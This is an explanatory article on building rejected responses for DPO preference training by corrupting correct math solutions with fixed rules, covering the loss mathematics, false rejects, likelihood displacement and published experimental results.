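# Rejected responses made by corrupting correct answers with fixed rules

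## What a rule-made rejected response is and how it is produced

After a language model has learned to predict text, it usually goes through further training to improve its answers. One family of methods, preference training, uses prompts that each come with two answers and a label marking the better one. The better answer is called the chosen response and the worse one the rejected response. Together with their prompt, they form a preference pair.

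A rule-made rejected response is a correct answer that a program has damaged by following a fixed procedure, called a corruption rule. The rule might replace the digits in a calculation with random ones, swap two names, flip an operator in a piece of code, or cut the text off before its end. In the usual procedure, the model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks one, which takes a lot of labour. With a corruption rule, nobody has to judge the answers, because the damaged one is always the rejected one. The main dispute about the method is whether a model trained on such pairs learns to avoid real mistakes or only to avoid text that looks damaged.

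### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A common method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to replace a two-stage procedure that first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO replaces both stages with training on a single loss function.

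The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. Every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training should raise the scores of the model's answers without letting the model drift far from its starting point, and a number β sets the price of drift. The model that strikes this balance best has a known form: its probability for an answer is the starting model's probability times exp(r/β), divided by a normalizing term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for r gives the score as β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term for the prompt. Subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt and that last term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

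$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response (w for "winner") and y_l the rejected one. D is the set of preference pairs, and E is the average over it. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to the whole response y after the prompt x. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from which DPO measures change. This copy is normally taken after supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on example answers. Δ(y) is the amount by which training has raised or lowered the log-probability of y relative to this copy.

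At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 for both responses and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.2 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected response by 4. The expression inside σ is then 0.2 × (1 − (−4)) = 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

The formula includes only two texts and which of them is preferred. It has no term for correctness, so any difference between the texts can help lower the loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected response has the dominant influence on this loss, so its source matters a good deal.

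### Three sources of rejected responses

The most direct source of rejected responses is the model's own failures. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave a model the training questions of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), about 7,500 from each. They sampled up to 100 solutions per question, stopping once they had at least one with the right final answer and one with a wrong one, which yielded about 13,000 pairs. These are natural errors, meaning the model made them while trying to answer correctly.

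A wrong final answer does not show where the solution went wrong, and finding the error takes more work. *MDPO* (2025) describes a pipeline in which GPT-4 searches a failed solution for the first calculation error. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) criticizes step-by-step labelling in general because human annotation is prohibitively expensive, GPT-4 may introduce biases, and it is unclear whether a step is "wrong" if the model later notices the slip and still reaches the right answer. Lu and colleagues partly avoided the search. They cut a correct solution at a random step, had the model continue from there at a rising temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is), and kept a continuation that ended in a wrong answer. The temperature started at 1.1 and rose by 0.05 per step to at most 1.4, because a constantly high value produced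 garbled strings instead of reasoning mistakes. This method sets the earliest point at which the error can occur, but not the kind of error.

Outside mathematics there is often no answer key. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how the developers got pairs for writing tasks by scoring sampled responses with their own reward model, while people built and annotated the pairs for instruction-following constraints by hand.

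A model can also write the error on request. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the model first solves a problem correctly. It then receives its own solution back one step at a time, with an instruction to introduce an error into the step without mentioning it. The instruction specifies one of five error types: a wrong calculation, a wrong substitution, an omitted term, a wrong order of terms or a wrong operator. These types come from mistakes seen in models' solutions. Each edit changes only around ten tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). This method needs no stronger model as annotator and no answer key beyond the one used to identify the correct solution. However, the person writing the prompt controls only the type of error, because the model chooses the actual edit.

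A corruption rule produces the rejected response without using a model. In the simplest published example, *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) replaces every digit in the steps of written GSM8K solutions with a random one and leaves all other characters unchanged.

| Source of the rejected response | Cost | Control over the error | Certainty that the answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled natural errors | Many generations per question and a check of each; more if someone must locate the wrong step | Little; the sampling settings affect how often errors occur and where they can start | As good as the checker, which may reject correct answers in an unexpected form |
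| Model-written errors | One prompted edit per step | The prompt requests a type; the model picks the edit | High in arithmetic, but it rests on the model having followed the instruction |
| Rule-made corruptions | Almost nothing | Exact, in both type and place | High where any change breaks the answer, and easy to check against the original |

The rule looks clearly better on these three criteria, but the table leaves out realism. A rule can only act on what it can find in the surface of the text, and drawing digits uniformly does nothing to make the result resemble a model's mistake.

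### Making a pair, step by step

In one GSM8K problem that Lahlou and colleagues use, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. The written solution has three lines: 48/2 = 24 clips in May, 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether, and a final line giving the answer as 72.

The first decision is which correct answer to start from. Lahlou and colleagues split the dataset's own 7,473 solutions, which average 4.57 steps, into single steps. The prompt is the question plus all the steps so far, and the chosen response is the next step. Xu and colleagues instead had the model write its own solutions and kept one whose final answer matched the key. A matching answer is decent evidence that the steps are right too. Lu and colleagues inspected 369 steps from solutions with correct final answers and found errors in 2. Dataset references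 can be wrong, however. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verification errors, reports that 11% of the references in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong. Corrupting a wrong reference produces a pair in which both answers are wrong but one is still labeled as chosen.

Next the program looks for places where the rule can act. For digit replacement these are the digits, and Lahlou and colleagues dropped every step that had none. So a step such as "she sold half as many in May" never enters the training set, however easily a model might get it wrong. Other rules are choosier. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, worked on long multiplication, and one of their rules imitates a slip in carrying. It searches an addition for columns that sum to 9 or 10, since those are the columns where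 one unit more or less decides whether there is a carry. (They used the errors to teach models to notice and repair mistakes, with supervised training instead of preference pairs, but the injection works the same way.)

Then the program picks a place and a replacement. Replacing all digits at random turned Natalia's first line into 32/4 = 19, which is a strange mistake because neither 32 nor 4 occurs in the problem. The rules of Wu and colleagues keep the wrong result closer to the correct one: add a random whole number between −10 and 10, or between −100 and 100; replace one digit; replace one digit with another at most 2 away from it; or replace two neighbouring digits. In steps that add numbers, they injected a carrying error half of the time, which turned 9872 + 86380 = 96252 into 106252. They chose the categories after reading errors that trained models had made, and tuned the frequencies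 on a separate model. Changing one digit of the result by at most 2 can turn Natalia's first line into 48/2 = 26.

After inserting a wrong number, the program can either leave the later text unchanged, which makes the error local, or carry the wrong number through to the end, which makes it a propagated error.

| Correct solution | Local error | Propagated error |
|---|---|---|
| 48/2 = 24 clips in May | 48/2 = 26 clips in May | 48/2 = 26 clips in May |
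| 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether | 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether | 48 + 26 = 74 clips altogether |
| The solution is 72 | The solution is 72 | The solution is 74 |

The version with the local error contradicts itself, because it computes 26, then uses 24 and arrives at the right answer. The propagated version has one false equation, and the later steps follow from it. It reads much more like a real failed solution, because a model that has written 26 normally continues with 26. In the samples of Lu and colleagues, errors spread into the later steps without any extra work.

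Local errors are far easier to make by rule than propagated ones. To propagate an error, the program must identify that the 24 in the second line came from the first, replace it with 26, and redo the addition. A simple search and replace for "24" would work here, but would go wrong in a problem where 24 was also a given quantity. GSM8K solutions contain machine-readable notes of each calculation that could help, though Lahlou and colleagues removed them.

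They avoided the choice differently, by using pairs of single steps, so no text follows the corrupted step. They also tried pairs that ran to the end of the solution, with the correct later steps left in place after the corrupted one, and accuracy on the GSM8K test fell from 58.30% to 57.01%. The drop is about 17 problems out of 1,319 and seems to come from a single comparison, so it is only weak evidence that unrepaired local errors do some harm.

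The program must check that the finished copy is actually wrong, and the right check depends on the kind of error. Comparing final answers works for the propagated version, which ends in 74 instead of 72, but not for the local version, which still ends in 72. For the local version, the program must compare the altered step with the original one. Testing whether each equation holds is not enough, because a random draw could turn 48/2 = 24 into 36/2 = 18, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong step for Natalia. A tolerant checker can also accept a wrong final answer. *Checking the Checkers* describes one that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, and a near-miss rule will sometimes produce such an answer.

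Many pipelines would then filter by edit distance. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. It is 1 for the local error above, 4 for the propagated error, and 5 for the single line 32/4 = 19. The aim of keeping it small is for the pair to differ in what the model is meant to learn and in little else. *DCRM* (2025) turns this idea into a measure of pair quality, which rises with the desired differences between the two responses and falls with their total distance. That total combines edit distance with the gap between the probabilities that the reference model gives to the two texts. One of these distances can be small while the other is large. This is likely with rule-made errors, since changing one digit is a minimal edit, yet the reference model may give the new digit a very low probability.

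Xu and colleagues kept an edited step only if its distance from the original was below a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 (evidently a share of the text's length), and accuracy varied little. MATH accuracy ranged from 59.3% to 59.9%, with the highest at 0.05, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 88.5% to 87.7% as the threshold rose. The filter probably matters more for errors written by a model, which may rewrite a whole sentence when asked to change one number, than for errors made by a rule that only replaces single digits.

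The last choice is how many rejected copies to make for each chosen answer. A rule can make a great many, since a step with five digits has 99,999 different corruptions, but more copies do not reliably help. When Lahlou and colleagues went from one copy to three, accuracy rose from 58.91% to 59.29% on GSM8K but fell from 35.04% to 33.07% on AQuA, a harder set of algebra problems. Xu and colleagues got their best results with one edited step per problem for Qwen2-7B and three for Llama-3.1-8B, which writes longer solutions. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, similarly found that with sampled responses, adding data by repeating prompts did not necessarily improve DPO. One copy seems a sensible default, with more used only if they improve results in a test on the model being trained.

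### Corrupted answers that are still correct

A false reject is a rejected response that is correct. The simplest case is a copy that the corruption rule leaves unchanged. If the rule replaces each of d digits with an independent draw from 0 to 9, each draw matches the old digit with probability 1/10, so the step stays the same with probability 10^(−d). For 48/2 = 24, which has five digits, that is one in 100,000. For the closing line, whose only digits are those of 72, it is one in 100, and for a step with a single digit it is one in 10. Lahlou and colleagues had 34,197 steps before they dropped those without digits; if every step contained two digits, a single pass would leave about 342 of them unchanged. They therefore repeated the draw until the new step differed from the original. A rule that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 also leaves the result unchanged one time in 21,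 unless the program excludes zero.

An unchanged copy is fairly harmless in DPO. When the two responses are identical, their terms in the loss always cancel, so the pair has no effect on training and only wastes computation. A copy that differs from the original but is still correct is harmful, because the loss then pushes down the probability of a correct answer. For example, a rule might swap the terms of 48 + 24 = 72 to give 24 + 48 = 72, or replace the digit in "Step 2:", which changes a label but leaves the mathematics intact. Checking only that the strings differ would let both pairs through. The same problem occurs with programs, where altered code that behaves exactly as before is called an equivalent mutant.

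Most changes to a number or symbol break a mathematical solution, but the swapped addition does not. Xu and colleagues reason that any such change breaks a solution, and that even small models therefore almost always succeed in injecting an error. Their distance filter would not reliably catch the swapped addition. As they define it, the filter sets only an upper limit on distance, so it would even accept a step that the model had returned unchanged.

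Sampled natural errors are worse in this respect. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had marked as wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of those answers were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these verdicts found one mistake. Most of the checker's errors involved answers containing ordinary words, formatting or notation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a typical case, in which a rule-based checker rejected the answer 0.028672 because the answer key had the same number written as 448/15625. On 500 MATH problems, that checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so all its mistakes fall on the rejected side of the pairs. The 38.5% comes from a large and varied collection of problems, and short word problems with whole-number answers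 should give a much lower rate.

Sampling from a weaker model can also produce rejected steps that are correct. Lahlou and colleagues made some rejected steps by asking a smaller model for the next step of a solution, assuming it would often be wrong. For the first line of the Natalia solution, the smaller model answered that she sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, "which is 24 clips". This step is correct, but it went into the rejected column. To address this, they also applied the digit rule to the smaller model's output.

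## What the DPO loss learns from a correct answer and its corrupted copy

Suppose the corrupted copy really is wrong. It differs from the correct answer in only one place, so the DPO loss simplifies enough to show what a model can and cannot learn from the pair.

### The margin for an edited pair

Write the chosen response as (a, t, c) and the rejected one as (a, t′, c). Here a is the shared beginning, t is the correct token, t′ is the token that the corruption rule put in its place, and c is the shared ending. In the Natalia problem with a local error, a is "48/2 =", t is 24, t′ is 26, and c is everything from "clips in May" to "The solution is 72". (Some models split 24 into two tokens. The "2" then belongs to a, and the argument stays the same.)

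A model's log-probability for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. Let δ(u | v) be the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of text u after text v, relative to the reference model. The loss depends on the margin M = Δ(y_w) − Δ(y_l). Writing out both terms, δ(a | x) appears in each and cancels, which leaves

$$M = \big[\delta(t\mid x,a)-\delta(t'\mid x,a)\big] + \big[\delta(c\mid x,a,t)-\delta(c\mid x,a,t')\big]$$

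Because the tokens in the shared beginning cancel, DPO gives the model no direct help with any it is unsure about. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out this drawback in *TAB-PO* for pairs of nearly identical data records. Likewise, a pair that corrupts the result of 48/2 gives no signal about the decision to divide by 2.

The part of M that compares t with t′ simplifies further. A model gives every possible next token a raw number, called a logit, then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Both tokens follow the same text, so they share that total, and the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. This part of the margin therefore measures only how far training has widened the gap between the logits of 24 and 26. If the model's usual mistake is to double 48 and write 96, the pair does nothing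 directly to discourage that. And if the reference model gave 26 a probability of 0.001, driving it to zero frees only 0.001 of probability for better answers, however large the margin becomes.

### The ending after a wrong number

The rest of M compares how likely the same ending, c, is after the right token and after the wrong one, 26. The loss falls if c becomes less likely after 26. But c contains "48 + 24 = 72", which is the correct next calculation for this problem. So when the program doesn't carry an error into later steps, training on this loss lowers the probability of a correct continuation after a mistake.

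Most of c has little net effect on the update. "Clips in May" is about equally likely after either number, so its contributions from the two responses nearly cancel. The 24 in the next line is different because it is unlikely after 26, and less likely tokens get larger updates. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) note in *GAW-PO* that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a total size of 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. That is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.95 and 1.96 for one with probability 0.02. Within c, the strongest downward push should therefore fall on the 24, where the rejected response returns to the correct number.

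A propagated error should do less of this damage. The loss still penalizes the addition in its ending, "48 + 26 = 74", even though it is correct given the 26. But the model already assigns the 26 a high probability there, so the penalty is weaker.

All this is deduced from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. Testing it would take little compute. One could give the model "48/2 = 26 clips in May" before and after training and compare how often it continues with 24. Lahlou and colleagues saw a small drop in accuracy when they left the correct later steps in place, which fits the deduction, but those pairs also differed in length.

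Other kinds of pairs provide some indirect evidence. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 repair rejected answers with targeted edits, then examined token probabilities in the wrong passages. The first token of a wrong passage typically had a low probability, while later tokens had much higher probabilities because they fit what came before. The researchers conclude that penalizing the later tokens as hard as the first may be a mistake. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) likewise concentrates the penalty on the tokens of a wrong solution that contribute most to the error. Jiang, Huang and colleagues also tried having a model damage the chosen answer, but performance dropped notably, which they attribute to models being bad at the task.

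Dutulescu and colleagues tested a similar idea on about 209,000 ordinary preference pairs. Before training, they computed the gradient of each rejected token and compared its direction with that of the chosen responses. Where the two pointed the same way, penalizing the token would work against the chosen response, so they reduced its penalty. Their formula gives each rejected token a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, whereas plain DPO gives every token a weight of 1. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 41.02 to 41.99. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so the choice of which tokens to penalize matters as well as the size of the penalty. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 45.45 to 49.81, but GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 33.26 to 29.76.

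### When a pair stops contributing

Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the loss for one pair as

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor σ(−βM) is a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. Removing it could make the model degenerate. Each pair has a single weight, which applies equally to every token, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out.

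| Margin M | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

At β = 0.1, once a pair's margin reaches 50, its gradient weight is about 1/75 of its starting value. The model therefore soon learns very little from corruptions that are easy to tell from the original.

How soon the loss saturates depends on how much text the rule changed. A margin of 50 means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. If the pair differs in one token and the text after it contributes nothing, the gap between two logits has to widen by 50, which is a large change. If the rule replaced 25 tokens, the gap only has to widen by 2 at each. So the loss should saturate much faster on an answer with all its numbers scrambled than on one with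 a single wrong digit.

The weight also doesn't depend on how strongly the reference model already preferred the correct answer. M starts at 0 for every pair, even one where the reference model gave the correct token a probability of 0.99 and the corrupted token a probability of one in a million. Such a pair starts at full weight, so part of early training goes into widening a gap that was already wide enough. If many corrupted answers share a feature that gives them away, learning that feature raises all their margins together. The weights of all these pairs then fall, even for pairs that could still have helped the model learn about real errors.

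Lowering β delays saturation, but it also means that training keeps pushing the two answers apart when the margin is already large. Dutulescu and colleagues trained with seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002. Plain DPO did best at around 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002, where even a margin of 50 leaves the gradient weight at 0.475. With their token weights, the average score at 0.002 was 47.82, better than plain DPO at any setting. This suggests that much of the collapse comes from repeatedly penalizing useful tokens.

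### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The loss depends only on the margin, which can grow while both responses lose probability. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 20, the margin is 18. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15, which looks like success, but the chosen response is now about seven times less likely.

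Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a decrease in both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment resembles training on an edited pair. They trained models on a single prompt, with a one-word answer as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely were harmless variants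 such as "yes" in lower case.

The explanation starts with how a model computes logits. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the hidden vector. To widen the gap between the logits of the preferred token t and the rejected token t′, training moves the hidden vector in the direction of t's vector minus that of t′. If the two tokens' vectors are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with t. Any third token whose vector points in that direction gains more than t does.

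In a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, 24 has the vector (2, 1), 26 has (2, 0), and a third number, 20, has (0, 3). The hidden vector starts at (2, 0), and training moves it in the direction (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1).

| Hidden vector | Margin | Probability of 24 | Probability of 26 | Probability of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
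| (2, 2) | 2 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| (2, 3) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The margin grows steadily, and the probability of 26 falls almost to zero, as intended. The probability of the correct answer rises at first but then falls, and the model ends up writing 20. In a real model the token vectors also change, which Razin and colleagues include in their analysis.

The chosen response's probability rises before it falls, which may help reconcile two findings. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one gradient step on a single pair raises this probability, and suggests that displacement may come from pairs interfering with each other. Razin and colleagues found displacement with a single pair, but after longer training. They also found that additional pairs can make it worse.

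### Whether near-copies are especially prone to it

The link between similar pairs and displacement depends on how similarity is measured. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups have blamed similar pairs for displacement, though each measured similarity differently. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat answers, by edit distance and trained separately on subsets of 512. Edit distance barely predicted displacement, since the chosen responses became more likely in nearly all the subsets. The close textual similarity between a correct answer and its corrupted copy is therefore not enough to conclude that such pairs are the worst ones to train on.

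What did predict displacement was a score of their own, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The higher the score of a subset, the more its chosen responses lost, without exception.

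Neither measure is conclusive for rule-made pairs. Even the closest pairs in UltraFeedback are separately written answers, which are very different from two texts that differ in one digit. CHES can also miss the risk of displacement when two responses differ only in their last token. All the hidden vectors behind them are then the same, so H_w = H_l and the score is exactly 0. The score is also 0 for "No" and "Never", where the displacement was severe. In such cases the similarity of the token vectors determines the outcome. Number tokens probably have similar vectors, so digit edits could also cause displacement, but a measurement on edited pairs would be better evidence than this argument.

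Razin and colleagues also trained models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses sampled from those models. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Their best remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This filtering does not suit a method whose pairs are all near-copies by design.

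### Protecting the chosen answer

Cho and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the logarithm. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response to 1 adds only 0.92 to the margin. Cutting the rejected one to 0.01 adds 2.3, and cutting it further adds more without limit. So the loss can approach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability toward zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. When they trained a small Qwen model with DPO for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, both responses lost probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also describes both probabilities tending toward zero.

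One remedy is to add a likelihood term, α times the negative log-probability of the chosen response, which is the loss used in ordinary supervised training. Xu and colleagues added one when training on injected errors because the pairs were so similar. On edited pairs, the term also restores the training signal for the shared beginning, which DPO cancels. However, the gradient weight on the chosen response's log-probability is βσ(−βM) + α, so with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the likelihood term is 20 times as strong as the DPO part at the start of training, and the ratio grows from there. Cho and colleagues found that a model trained this way drifted far from the reference model.

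They propose to bound the rejected term instead. Their Bounded-DPO replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

With λ = 0.5, the mixture never falls below half of the reference probability, so reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds at most log 2, about 0.69, to the margin. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more probable. When training on a single pair, the chosen response is guaranteed to keep at least half of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

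| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive (penalty if the chosen response falls below the reference) | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. Bounded-DPO came first in all three columns, but the leads are small and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Its 2.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K amounts to 33 problems out of 1,319, which could be due to chance.

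The Bounded-DPO experiments did not use edited pairs, where the bound should have an additional effect. In plain DPO, the pushes on the shared beginning are equal and opposite. In Bounded-DPO, the downward push from the rejected response is multiplied by λπ_θ(y_l)/π_mix(y_l), which is 0.5 at the start of training and goes to 0 as the model's probability of the rejected response goes to 0. The shared beginning therefore gets a net upward push, much as if the loss included a likelihood term. This follows from the formula and still needs to be tested.

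The best evidence on near-identical pairs comes from Fodeh and colleagues. Their models extract structured records from text, such as the topic codes that apply to a patient's message. The rejected records are valid ones with a small error, such as a label swapped for one the model often confuses with it. On the patient messages, only about 20% of the output tokens determine whether a record is correct. The researchers scored six models on these messages using three F1 measures. F1 combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct, here on a scale to 100. Adding plain DPO after supervised training changed scores by an average of 0.00 points, with the 18 differences ranging from −5.1 to +3.8. Their own method, which adds a likelihood term only for chosen-response tokens whose current probability is below 0.87, gained 3.84 points on average.

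Plain DPO clearly failed on the edited pairs, and protecting the chosen response brought a sizeable gain. The cause is less certain, partly because the main comparison has no run with more supervised training alone, which might have produced part of the gain. Also, when the threshold was lowered from 0.87 to 0.25, so that the term protected only the least likely tokens, one model's score for topic codes fell from 80.49 to 61.58, below the 74.80 that plain DPO had reached with no such protection.

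## Changed digits, operators and steps in mathematical solutions

A program can corrupt any of the digits, operators, terms or steps in a written mathematical solution. Its choice determines what a model can learn from the pair of correct and corrupted solutions, because everything before the first changed token cancels out in the DPO loss.

### What each rule changes

One GSM8K training problem that Lahlou and colleagues reproduce is about John, who puts $25 in his piggy bank every month for 2 years and then spends $400 of it on his car. The question is how much he has left. The solution takes three steps:

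1. 12 × 2 = 24 months
2. 25 × 24 = 600 dollars saved
3. 600 − 400 = 200 dollars left

| Rule | Correct | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 12 × 2 = 24 | 70 × 5 = 38 |
| Near-miss number | 25 × 24 = 600 | 25 × 24 = 610 |
| Swapped operator, old result | 600 − 400 = 200 | 600 + 400 = 200 |
| Swapped operator, new result | 600 − 400 = 200 | 600 + 400 = 1000 |
| Dropped term | 600 − 400 = 200 dollars left | 600 dollars left |
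| Reordered terms | 600 − 400 = 200 | 400 − 600 = 200 |
| Reordered steps | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Deleted step | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |

Random digit replacement changes the inputs of a calculation as well as its result. The five digit positions in 12 × 2 = 24 can be filled in 100,000 ways, and only 386 of them make a true equation, even if numbers such as 07 are allowed. Nearly every random corruption is therefore false as arithmetic, whatever the problem was. The inputs are usually wrong too, and numbers that don't come from the problem, such as 70 and 5, can reveal the corruption.

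Because the inputs change, the pair never compares a right and a wrong result of the same calculation. The loss can fall if 24 becomes more likely after "12 × 2 =", or if 38 becomes less likely after "70 × 5 =". Both changes would improve the model's arithmetic, but on different calculations. A near-miss rule keeps the inputs, so the loss compares 600 with 610 after the same text. This teaches calculation much more directly, but it teaches nothing else.

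Swapping an operator can produce a step that is wrong even though its arithmetic is correct. Suppose the correct step is 600 − 400 = 200 and the program changes minus to plus. If it keeps the old result, 600 + 400 = 200 is a false equation. If it recomputes the result, 600 + 400 = 1000 is true, and the step is wrong only because John spent the 400 instead of saving it. The correct and corrupted responses first differ at the operator, so the loss compares minus with plus after "600", which is the choice a model gets wrong when it misunderstands the story. Changing only the result leaves the operator the same in both responses, so it doesn't train that choice. The program needs to check that the new result differs from the old one, since 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2 and 7 × 1 equals 7 ÷ 1.

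Dropping a term imitates a mistake such as forgetting an expense. Reordering terms makes subtractions and divisions wrong but leaves sums and products correct, so a program should apply this rule only to subtractions and divisions.

Rules that change whole steps are harder to get right, because reordering steps doesn't always make a solution wrong. Each of John's steps needs the result of the one before, so any other order is wrong. But a solution that works out the cost of some apples and then some pears can take them in either order. A program can check whether one step depends on another by looking for the result of the first among the inputs of the second, although a number that appears in both by coincidence will cause a false match.

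Deleting a step is an even more doubtful way to make a rejected response. Without step 2, both of John's remaining equations are true and the answer is still 200. Someone who did the multiplication in their head might write the same solution. Labelling it as rejected teaches the model to show more of its work, which may be useful but has little to do with correctness.

Deleting a step works differently when each response is a single step. If step 2 is deleted, the prompt ends after step 1, the chosen response is step 2, and the rejected response is step 3. Both responses are unedited sentences from a correct solution, so the rejected response's only fault is that it comes too early.

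The main experiments on mathematical preference pairs change part of a step. Lahlou and colleagues replaced digits with random ones. In *Subtle Errors Matter*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had models edit their own solutions in three ways: REPLACE changes a number or symbol, SWAP exchanges two terms, and DELETE removes one.

### Training on random digits

Lahlou and colleagues call their approach PORT, for preference optimization on reasoning traces. They first gave Falcon2-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, three passes of supervised training on the 34,197 single steps from GSM8K. They then ran one pass of DPO on the digit-corrupted pairs, with β at 0.2. Both stages used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

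The researchers measured accuracy on three tests: GSM8K's own test questions, AQuA's harder multiple-choice algebra problems, and ARC-Challenge's multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt included worked examples, five for the mathematical tests and 25 for ARC. ARC comes without written reasoning, so GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for its examples and the researchers filtered it by hand.

| Falcon2-11B after | GSM8K (1,319 questions) | AQuA (254) | ARC-Challenge (1,172) |
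|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| Supervised training | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| DPO, one digit-corrupted copy | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| DPO, three digit-corrupted copies | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |

DPO started from the supervised model, so the effect of the corrupted pairs should be measured against that model. DPO with one copy gained 3.5 points on GSM8K (46 questions) and 4.3 points on AQuA (11 questions). On ARC, it ended one question below the untrained model. Lahlou and colleagues suspect that ARC needs different skills, which seems reasonable because its science questions rarely depend on arithmetic.

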